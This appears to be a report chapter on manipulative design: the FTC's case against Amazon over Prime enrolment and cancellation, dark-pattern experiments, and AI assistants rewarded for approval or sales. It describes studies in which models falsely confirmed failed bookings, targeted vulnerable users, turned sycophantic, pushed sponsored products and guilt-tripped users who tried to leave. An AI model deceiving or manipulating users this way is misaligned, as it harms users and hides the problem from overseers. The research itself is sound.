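The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, claiming that millions of people had joined Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and streaming, without realising it and then struggled to leave. Prime costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year, and Amazon printed the monthly price in small type at the bottom of its main sign-up page. Comparing the first price with the last, as the CMA does under the drip-pricing ban, would therefore reveal little, and a court had to judge a whole sequence of screens to decide the case.

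### Joining during checkout

Judge John Chun's *Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes the Amazon Prime screens. Until October 2022, a shopper who had come to buy something else could see four of them.

1. **Shipping.** The options included free fast delivery with a trial of Prime. Amazon selected this option in advance, according to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023).
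2. **Payment.** The shopper chose a card on a page that did not mention Prime.
3. **The Prime offer.** A large orange button marked "Get FREE Same-Day Delivery" enrolled the shopper in Prime. A blue link read "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery". The shopper had to click one or the other to continue.
4. **Final checkout.** Shoppers who had declined saw two more offers, including a button marked "Try Prime FREE for 30 days". Amazon showed the price and renewal terms only after they clicked it, and they then had to click "Delete" to remove Prime from the order.

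The orange button enrolled people even if they abandoned their purchase. After the trial, Amazon charged the saved card until the customer cancelled.

Most of the large text was true, since delivery was free with the trial. But the button mentioned the delivery but not the subscription, so someone who read only the large text could miss the monthly charge. In some versions, Amazon also told shoppers they would "save" by joining when their order already qualified for free shipping, which is close to false.

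### Leaving through "Iliad"

Amazon's internal name for the Prime cancellation process was "Iliad", the title of Homer's epic about the Trojan War. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel, compared with one or two clicks to join.

| Page | What the member saw | How to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Offers to share benefits or get a reminder | "End Membership", which did not end it |
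| Marketing | A summary of the member's use of Prime, with links to deals and videos | "Cancel My Benefits", which did not cancel them |
| Offers | Other payment plans and a warning about lost offers | "Continue to Cancel" |
| Final page | Choices to keep, pause or end the membership | A button that did end it |

Many of the other links took members out of the cancellation process without ending their subscription. A pause or a cheaper plan is a real alternative for some people, but Amazon could have offered both on one page.

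In 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon changed "Cancel My Benefits" to "Continue to Cancel". It did not make the same change in the United States until October 2022. It introduced a shorter, two-page process there in March 2023, three months before the FTC sued.

### What the court decided

The FTC relied on section 5 and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law. ROSCA applies to online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. It requires the seller to:

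- disclose all material terms clearly and conspicuously before obtaining billing information;
- obtain the customer's express informed consent before charging them;
- provide simple ways to stop recurring charges.

Chun refused to dismiss the case in May 2024 (*Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, 2024). Both sides later asked him to rule without a trial, which a judge can do only if no reasonable jury could disagree. He ruled on 17 September 2025.

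| Question | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Does ROSCA cover Prime? | Yes |
| Did Amazon take billing details before disclosing the terms? | Yes, in breach of ROSCA |
| Were the terms clear and conspicuous? | For the jury |
| Did customers give informed consent? | For the jury |
| Was cancellation simple? | For the jury |

Chun found only one breach, which concerned the order of the screens. Amazon collected card details on the payment page and gave Prime's terms on the next one. The company replied that it disclosed the terms at the same time as it obtained consent to use the card, but the statute requires companies to disclose the terms before they collect card details.

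Anyone with screenshots can check this requirement, as with the UK's drip-pricing ban. But meeting it shows little about whether a design is manipulative, since a company could show its terms first and still word the buttons misleadingly. Both sides had evidence on the questions closer to manipulation. Amazon's evidence suggested, for example, that shoppers are used to seeing a plain "No Thanks" link beside a coloured button and understand what each does. The parties settled before a jury could decide these questions, so the case is a weaker precedent on misleading design than the size of the settlement suggests.

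The rule about timing would apply directly to an assistant that sells subscriptions. Chun accepted that a company may offer to use a card it has on file, but only after disclosing the terms. An assistant with access to a saved card would therefore have to state the price and renewal terms before asking to use it.

### Amazon's records as evidence

Much of the FTC's evidence came from Amazon's own files. A 2019 document recorded that "customers sign up without knowing they did", and another described unintended enrolment as "an unspoken cancer". Amazon's surveys of people who cancelled showed that many had joined by accident, although the FTC's public complaint blacks out the percentages.

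Amazon also knew what happened when it made the page clearer. Chun found that Neil Lindsay, then the executive in charge of Prime, knew that changes to the enrolment button had reduced enrolment without consent. The FTC alleges that executives nevertheless chose to protect subscriber numbers:

- In mid-2018, Lindsay declined to make changes that would have prevented unintended enrolment.
- In June 2019, another executive, Russell Grandinetti, told staff not to address the problem unless they could maintain the number of subscribers.
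- In December 2020, Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, a vice-president, took part in a decision to reverse changes that would have helped.

According to the FTC, an internal memo rejected "clarifying" the process because it would cause a "shock" to business performance. One employee complained to Ghani that "we are not even telling customers what they are signing up for".

Amazon disputed this account. Several employees testified that few people joined unintentionally, and the company pointed to a team it had set up to reduce shoppers' frustration. A fall in sign-ups also doesn't by itself prove that shoppers had been misled, because a clearer page might put off people who would have liked Prime.

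How people behave after joining can help resolve this. Suppose a company randomly shows 1,000 shoppers its old page and 1,000 a clearer one. On the old page, 100 people join and 60 of them use the service over the next three months. On the clearer page, 80 join and 60 use it. The clearer page produces 20 fewer members but just as many users, so the old page was probably enrolling people who did not want the service. If only 45 of the people who joined through the clearer page had used the service, some of the lost members would probably have valued it.

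The FTC had evidence of this kind about cancellation. Many members who entered Iliad without completing it used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days. People who failed to cancel also tended not to click a button to keep their membership, and might have just gone to another page.

Unlike StubHub's sales figures, Amazon's surveys and memos helped explain why people had signed up. They were also evidence of what the company knew, which matters for civil penalties. Chun thought the evidence was strong enough for a jury to consider. He also held that Lindsay and Ghani would be personally liable if Amazon was, because they had authority over the screens and repeatedly received reports of the problems.

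A developer can create similar evidence when it tunes an AI assistant. If it tests two versions, learns that users understand the price better with one, and releases the other because it sells more, its records will look much like Amazon's. If it instead trains the assistant directly to increase sales, there may be no rejected alternative and no memo.

Companies might respond by testing less or by not recording what they learn. But Cineplex's penalty shows the risk of having no evidence to offer, and a developer without records could also struggle to show that its assistant's sales came from useful advice.

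Investigators also have to obtain the records. The FTC accused Amazon of systematically abusing legal privilege, which lets companies withhold confidential communications with their lawyers. The court ruled for the agency in its *Order Granting FTC's Motion for Sanctions* (2025).

### The $2.5 billion settlement

The trial began on 22 September 2025, and the parties settled on its fourth day, as Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and put $1.5 billion into a refund fund. The total is about a tenth of the $25 billion that the FTC says Prime earns each year in subscription fees. Lindsay and Ghani pay nothing but are bound by the settlement for three years. Amazon made no general admission of wrongdoing, and PBS News' *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*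 quotes its statement that it had "always followed the law".

The refund terms in the court's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) treat low use of Prime as a sign that someone didn't mean to join. People who signed up through the disputed screens between June 2019 and June 2025 get an automatic refund if they used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. Those who used up to ten can file a claim.

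Each refund is capped at $51, less than four monthly payments at the current price. Someone who paid unknowingly for a year or more would recover only part of the money, though the FTC describes the refunds as "full relief" for an estimated 35 million people. Any money left in the fund goes back to Amazon once customers have received at least $1 billion.

For ten years, Amazon must also follow rules about the design of its screens:

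- The sign-up button must mention Prime membership, as in "Join Prime".
- Customers must have a clear way to decline, without wording such as "no thanks, I don't want free shipping".
- The sign-up page must always show the price and the automatic renewal.
- Customers must be able to cancel through the medium they used to join, and the process must not be difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming.

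For the first five years, Amazon must also keep a copy of every distinct sign-up and cancellation screen, including any text behind links. This is feasible for a website, but an assistant writes new text for each user, so the equivalent would be storing conversations and past versions of the model. The settlement does not expressly require Amazon to keep the results of its design tests, which is surprising because such records were so useful to the FTC.

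### How strongly design affects choices

Prime's screens are an example of dark patterns, designs that deceive, pressure or obstruct people so that they make choices they otherwise wouldn't. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested the effect of such designs on a representative sample of American consumers.

They told participants that they had automatically enrolled them in an identity-theft protection plan, then randomly varied how hard it was to decline.

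- The control group could simply accept or decline.
- The mild design offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options". People who chose the latter had to confirm that they did not want protection and give a reason.
- The aggressive design added several screens of information that people could not skip immediately, followed by a confusingly worded question.

Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged them and explained the deception afterwards, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*. Strahilevitz (2022) later presented the results to California's privacy regulator.

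| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, if people who quit the study count as declining |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

More than half of the people who accepted under the mild design would probably have declined on the plain screen, compared with about one in eight in the StubHub experiment.

The aggressive design worked best but also annoyed people, and the figures imply that about 12% of them quit. The mild design more than doubled acceptance without a similar backlash, although it affected people with less education more. The weaker backlash makes mild designs harder to catch. A company that tracks complaints would learn to avoid the aggressive version and keep the mild one, and an assistant trained on both sales and user satisfaction could learn to do the same.

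In another experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that the design affected decisions far more than the price did. But survey participants have little reason to study an unfamiliar plan carefully, and some may have accepted it just to finish the survey.

People who care about a choice cannot reliably protect themselves from manipulative design, though sceptics argue that they will. In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues tested the privacy settings of a video-streaming website. Obstruction, preselected options and confusing wording led people to give up private information even when the researchers had told them to protect as much of it as possible. Repeated requests also worked. Some people did get past the designs, so determination helps.

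### Is "dark pattern" too vague to enforce?

IAPP's *A View from DC* cites *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a 2022 FTC staff report, as the agency's most direct account of dark patterns. The report describes four kinds of design: those that create false beliefs, such as fake countdown timers; those that hide or delay important information, including drip pricing; those that lead to unauthorised charges; and those that undermine privacy choices.

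The term "dark patterns" covers everything from lies to tedious menus. In its *Motion to Dismiss*, Amazon called the FTC's "dark patterns" theory unconstitutionally vague. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *FTC v. Amazon.com, Inc* similarly argues that regulating such designs through lawsuits gives businesses no fair notice of what the law forbids. According to MediaPost's *FTC Can Proceed With 'Dark Patterns' Charges Against Amazon*, Amazon also argued that advertisers routinely use layout and colour to persuade. That argument is reasonable for an orange button beside a blue link, since nobody can say exactly how much contrast is too much.

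Courts do not have to decide whether something is a dark pattern. Judge Chun asked whether Prime's terms were clear and conspicuous, whether customers had consented and whether cancellation was simple. He adopted Amazon's own definition of "simple", which was "readily understood or performed". He rejected the vagueness defence and noted that Amazon had called ROSCA a "clear statute" earlier in the case.

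He also rejected Amazon's free-speech defence, because ROSCA regulates how companies sell things online and burdens their speech only incidentally. That reasoning should cover an assistant that signs users up for a subscription, but would be harder to extend to one that only gives advice.

The reply answers the constitutional objection better than the practical one. A company still cannot be sure whether a jury would consider six clicks simple. A list of banned designs, which the EU is considering, would give it more certainty. Dickinson prefers to rely on general law because "Fraud is still fraud". The Prime case only partly supports him. Old standards were flexible enough for the case against Amazon to reach trial, but the only violation the court found before the settlement was of a specific requirement in a law written for internet sales.

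## Assistants rewarded for users' approval, clicks or purchases

Amazon's executives kept a sign-up page after their staff told them it was confusing customers. But when a developer trains an assistant on users' reactions, the training can reinforce misleading replies without anyone noticing that they mislead. Researchers have mostly studied this with simulated users, because repeatedly training an assistant on real people's ratings is expensive and may harm those people. OpenAI has also described a case involving real users of its product.

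### A failed booking

In an early demonstration, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The simulated users' satisfaction was the only reward.

In one setting, the user asks for a booking and the booking software returns an error that only the assistant can see. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded or carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

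The false confirmation is plainly deceptive. The remark about the weather could be accurate, but it could still count as a misleading omission because it hides the failed booking and may change the user's decision to travel.

The researchers then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead. Similarly, an assistant that a seller forbids to hide fees could learn another harmful tactic.

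In a further experiment, users sought support for harmful desires such as drug use. Only 2% would reward the assistant for encouraging them, and these users' background descriptions hinted that they would. The assistant learned to encourage those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

These results depend on how the researchers designed the simulated users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The results show what training can produce when some ratings reward bad behaviour, but not how many real people give such ratings.

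### Pitches that win simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for winning customers, voters and social media readers. For the sales task, the model wrote two pitches for an electronics product based on its Amazon description. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different life stories, who commented on the pitches and each chose one. Training made the model more likely to write pitches like the one most customers chose. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

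Another model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for problems. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
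| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two different training runs. The 14% is a relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 misleading pitches to 27 across 1,024 products. The untrained model produced between 18 and 26 misleading pitches in each of three checks, so the increase could easily be noise.

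Llama's result was clearer with a second simulated audience, defined by traits such as age and income: misleading pitches rose from about 25 to 37. But election disinformation did not rise on average with that audience, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate after training with either audience, so rewarding popularity made the models less truthful only in some cases.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by the trained Llama model and one by the untrained version. In 56.2% of 925 comparisons, people said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy. Wording that appeals to simulated customers can therefore appeal to real people, although no one in this test actually bought anything.

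GPT-4o checked the pitches for claims that departed from the product description. In one example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the description did not mention. A pitch that stressed a product's good points and left out its faults could pass this check, so the figures provide little evidence about framing.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI explains what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

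OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, and that users like. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used its memory of users and brought in more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

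The updated model flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests had generally gone well, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It had also A/B tested the model with a small group of users, tracking their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched it.

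StubHub's ticket-fee test had the same weakness, since it recorded what people chose and not whether they understood the price. The expert testers came closer to finding the problem because they talked to the model themselves. OpenAI has since said it will let concerns like theirs block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and will test for sycophancy before releases.

This is better evidence than the simulations provide that real people's approval can make an assistant more harmful. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a test of the ratings' effect alone.

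Consumer law is limited here because encouraging someone's anger is not a misleading claim about a product. An EU authority could argue that flattery keeps people using or paying for ChatGPT, but it would have to show that the flattery was likely to distort their decision to do so.

### When honesty earns the reward

User feedback often rewards good answers. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In 2022 the company reported that training on paid raters' judgements had reduced how often a model invented facts when working from a supplied text, from 41% of answers to 21%. Paid raters may be harder to exploit than users. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the rater, so it cannot learn to target that person's weaknesses.

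Much depends on whether people find out the truth before they give their rating. Suppose 80% of users approve when an assistant tells them their flight is booked, and 30% approve when it admits that the booking failed. If a share d of users discover a false confirmation before rating it, and all of them disapprove, the lie's approval rate is 80% × (1 − d). The lie earns more than the truth when

0.8(1 − d) > 0.3, or d < 0.625.

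The developer can therefore reward honesty by waiting to collect ratings until most people have tried to travel. This works less well for framing, because someone who avoids a quiet hotel after an assistant hints at noise won't find out that the hint was misleading.

The most relevant field evidence comes from Javo, a commercial sales agent. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) describes how his company trained it on real conversations. Part of the training used pairs of replies given at similar points in a conversation. The preferred reply was followed by progress, such as a booking or a stated wish to buy, and the other was followed by the customer stalling or leaving.

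The company then randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to different kinds of help. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with having no agent. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo led to 21.6% more purchases, bookings or enquiries than GPT-5.2 with the same interface and tools. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages, compared with 0.56% for GPT-5.2. Returns, cancellations and complaints were no higher than without an agent.

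Training an assistant on successful sales evidently doesn't have to make it lie. However, Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and nobody independent reviewed the statistics.

Javo also seems to have needed separate training to be honest. The company added 34,000 examples that taught the model not to make claims that aren't in the catalogue or offer unauthorised discounts. The table compares three versions on simulated sales conversations and on retail tasks that require the agent to follow store policy.

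| Version | Simulated sales score, out of 10 | Retail tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before any sales training | 5.73 | 65% |
| Sales training without the added examples | 7.13 | 58% |
| Full training, as used on the websites | 7.01 | 73% |

Sales training alone made the model worse at following store policy. With the added examples, it became better at this than it was at the start, and its sales score dropped by an amount small enough to be chance. This undermines any argument that a seller would lose too many sales by training for honesty.

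The auditors looked for unsupported claims, unauthorised offers and pressure tactics such as false scarcity, but they did not measure whether Javo gave customers a fair picture of their alternatives. Low return rates don't show whether it did, since people tend to defend their own purchases, as Santana and colleagues found in their drip-pricing experiments.

### A chatbot with books to promote

Several experiments have measured what real people do when a chatbot favours a sponsor. The researchers told the chatbot to promote certain products, so the results show how well persuasive wording works but not whether training on sales would produce such wording.

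*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) is an early proof of concept. An assistant based on GPT-4 asked people about their preferences and subtly steered them towards one product, which significantly changed their choices.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a larger test with 2,012 regular readers of eBooks. Participants chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly chose one in five of the books participants saw to be "sponsored", so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. Some participants used a search engine, and the rest talked to one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

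| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Score for identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books listed first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

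The last column gives the average share of people's guesses that were correct, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of participants who used the openly persuading chatbot said they had noticed any bias.

The neutral chatbot is a good reference presentation because, although it put sponsored books first, it described them in much the same way as the others. The persuading chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, so its wording changed the choice of at least one participant in three. The five models did not differ significantly.

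The persuading chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer. It often described the other books flatly or with caveats, and these two tactics predicted whether people chose a sponsored book better than any of its ways of praising the sponsored ones. It rarely made up information. Because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, the study cannot prove which tactics caused people to choose a sponsored book.

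A ban on false statements would miss most of this behaviour. The EU principle that disproportionate emphasis can mislead fits it much better. If the promotion was undisclosed, an authority could also rely on the rules against hiding commercial intent.

The evidence of harm is weaker. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. When participants in the persuasion groups learned which books were sponsored and that the chatbot had been promoting them, about 5% more of them took the money. The corresponding change in the search group was about 1%. Only 30% to 39% of each group had kept their book before learning about the promotion, but most of those people still kept it afterward. As with StubHub, it is easier to show that decisions changed than that anyone suffered a substantial injury.

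People were also choosing a cheap book that they did not have to pay for. They might compare alternatives more carefully before buying a sofa, but a real advertiser could match products to users' tastes instead of promoting them at random.

### Whether labels help

In the book experiment, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference could be due to chance. Allowing for sampling error, the true reduction might be as much as 12 points, and even then most of the chatbot's influence would remain. The researchers also recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

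In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that inserted personalised advertisements into its answers. The 179 participants used a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. Even with the label, about half the participants noticed no advertisements. Participants found replies with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than ordinary replies, but trusted the chatbot less when it labelled the advertisements. A company therefore has a commercial reason to make the label easy to overlook.

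Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do may work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot behaved the same way for everyone.

| What participants saw | Average change in support for the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
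| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label added almost no information, because at least 98% of every group already knew they were talking to an AI. The fuller disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal its persuasive goal. This may explain why it worked better than Salvi's labels, which disclosed that some books were sponsored but not how the chatbot would argue for them. However, the topics were political, and shoppers may react differently.

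When an assistant has been rewarded for sales during training, there may be no persuasive instruction to quote. Its developer could still disclose the reward, for instance by writing, "We trained this assistant to increase our sales." That might make people more sceptical of the advice as a whole.

General warnings do less against flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a sycophantic chatbot in an experiment with 2,610 participants. One banner warned that the chatbot might agree with people "even when you are wrong". The banners changed people's opinion of the chatbot but did not reduce its influence. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible reason. Several participants in that study accepted a chatbot's praise for a risky decision to stop taking medication because they expected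 chatbots to be agreeable.

Warnings may have to arrive at the right moment. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built a separate program that monitors a conversation and alerts the user when it detects a dark pattern. Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the program and 53.7% with immediate warnings. Yet 80% of the 150 participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, and the warnings did not significantly improve their awareness.

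People can therefore resist manipulation they cannot point out, and those who notice it may still give in. Asking users whether they felt manipulated would be a poor test of whether an assistant had misled them. For the same reason, a company should not be able to rely on a disclosure merely because people saw it. Cineplex's explanation of its booking fee failed because few customers would take it in, and a "Sponsored" label that leaves choices almost unchanged may be little better.

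### Advertising in today's assistants

Assistants now carry advertisements. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google put them in AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning money at a rate of about $100 million a year.

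*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) describes the companies' published terms. At launch, ChatGPT users could avoid advertisements by paying for a Plus or Pro subscription or accepting fewer free messages a day. Google uses both the user's question and the generated answer to select advertisements for AI Overviews. Microsoft uses signals from the conversation to make advertisements more relevant.

OpenAI's stated policy at launch was to label advertisements, show them separately from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. Advertisements that follow such a policy are closer to the sponsored search results in the book experiment, which barely changed people's choices, than to the persuading chatbot. An enforcer could also treat the policy as a promise. A company that let advertisers influence the answers would then be misrepresenting its own service.

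Advertisements kept separate from an assistant's replies can still affect how its developer trains it. Longer conversations leave room for more ads, so the developer has a reason to reward replies that keep people talking. Some companion chatbots give such replies when users try to say goodbye. When users can buy things inside the chat, a feature OpenAI introduced in September 2025, the developer can also see which conversations ended in a sale. It could use those records to reward the assistant for sales, even if no advertiser paid for a recommendation.

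### No fixed page to inspect

Because an assistant, unlike a website, words its answers differently for each user, researchers have tried to measure manipulation with standard sets of questions.

DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, was the first well-known benchmark of this kind. It tests a model with 660 prompts and uses other language models to check the replies for six dark patterns, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products and changing the meaning of a text the user wanted rewritten. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that it found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. Those models are now old, and the figure includes behaviour that would often fall outside consumer law, such as claiming human feelings.

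More recent tests look at effects on people or at commercial advice. ImpactBench, released by the MIT Media Lab in 2026, uses 375 measures to compare 14 AI systems, partly by simulating longer conversations. *Just Ask for a Table* builds on a study by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, after mild encouragement from the operator. In its own tests on 12 models, a short request for a comparison table largely removed the sponsor's advantage.

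A table helps because it puts the rival's price next to the sponsor's, much like the line of text that helped travellers in the drip-pricing experiments. But users have to think to ask for one, and most of the book buyers did not suspect bias. A regulator could instead require the assistant to show the comparison by default.

Standard tests can also miss an assistant that treats only some people badly. Williams and colleagues tested their manipulative models for sycophancy and toxicity using existing benchmarks, and many scored about the same as before training. The model that exploited only 2% of users showed no difference. Adding ordinary safety training improved the scores but left much of the harmful behaviour in place. Good benchmark results are therefore weak evidence that a company's assistant is not manipulative.

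Reading conversations at random doesn't solve this problem. If an assistant misleads 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 30 conversations has a 55% chance of seeing no misleading ones (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55).

Even a reviewer who reads the right conversation may see nothing wrong. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to study an assistant that favours a sponsor through the questions it asks. Suppose a sponsored hotel has an excellent pool but stands on a noisy road. The assistant asks whether the user would like a pool but never asks about noise. The user answers truthfully, and the assistant recommends the hotel that best fits the answer. The conversation contains no false statement or unfair description, and the sponsored hotel may be the best choice for some users.

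An investigator can detect this kind of steering by comparing many conversations. They can invent pairs of users who make the same request but differ in a single trait, then compare the replies. They can also choose the sponsor at random, as Salvi and colleagues did, and check whether a hotel gets warmer descriptions or more helpful questions when it is the sponsor. They can also compare the assistant with its version from before any sales training.

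Anyone with access to an assistant can test it with invented pairs of users. Usually only the company can change the sponsor or run an earlier version, so an authority would need the power to make it do so. The results would show how an assistant tends to behave, not what it did to a particular customer. These results should be enough for the FTC's deception test, which asks whether a practice is likely to mislead. They would be harder to use in an EU case that depended on a cognitive bias, because the Court of Justice requires proof that the practice distorted behaviour in the particular situation.

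## Companion chatbots that discourage users from leaving

Companion chatbots offer friendship, romance or emotional support, so the conversation is the product. Their makers earn from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and tend to earn more when people stay longer. This gives the makers a commercial interest in how a chatbot replies when a user says goodbye.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion chatbots reply when users say goodbye. They first measured how often users do this. Across three sets of conversations, users said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations, and the rate was above half among some of the longest. The app can use a goodbye to detect that a user is about to leave while there is still time to reply.

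### How companion apps answer a goodbye

The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot before sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers sorted the 200 replies from each app by hand.

Five of the apps tried to hold the user back in an average of 37.4% of their replies. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never did. It focuses on mental health, and its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

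| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% |
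| Pretending to restrain the user | Grabbing the user's arm | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the conversation | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.

On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Some of these may have been written as jealous or possessive, so the high rates may partly reflect users' taste in fiction. But GPT-4o made only casual conversation, and Replika, which gives each user a single companion, still used these tactics in almost a third of its replies.

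De Freitas and colleagues could not tell where the behaviour came from. A developer might have written it into the chatbot's instructions, or might have rewarded long conversations in training without asking for replies that make users feel guilty.

### What kept people talking

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a chatbot built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie either wished them a calm and peaceful day or used one of five manipulative tactics. Participants could leave by clicking a prominent button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same manipulative replies, or a plainer neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

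| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Time stayed | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint at something the user will miss | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretended restraint | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Leaving hurts the chatbot | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

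All five tactics kept people longer. The hint worked best because it made people curious. The other tactics also made people angry, and angry participants wrote more messages, often to object, but anger did not explain why people stayed longer. Enjoyment explained none of the effects. Neither did guilt, perhaps because people feel they owe little to a chatbot they have used for only 15 minutes. These explanations rely on participants' later reports of their feelings, so they are less certain than the effects themselves.

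The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept chatting after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they replied politely. After Jessie pretended to grab one participant's arm, the participant offered to come back after eight that evening.

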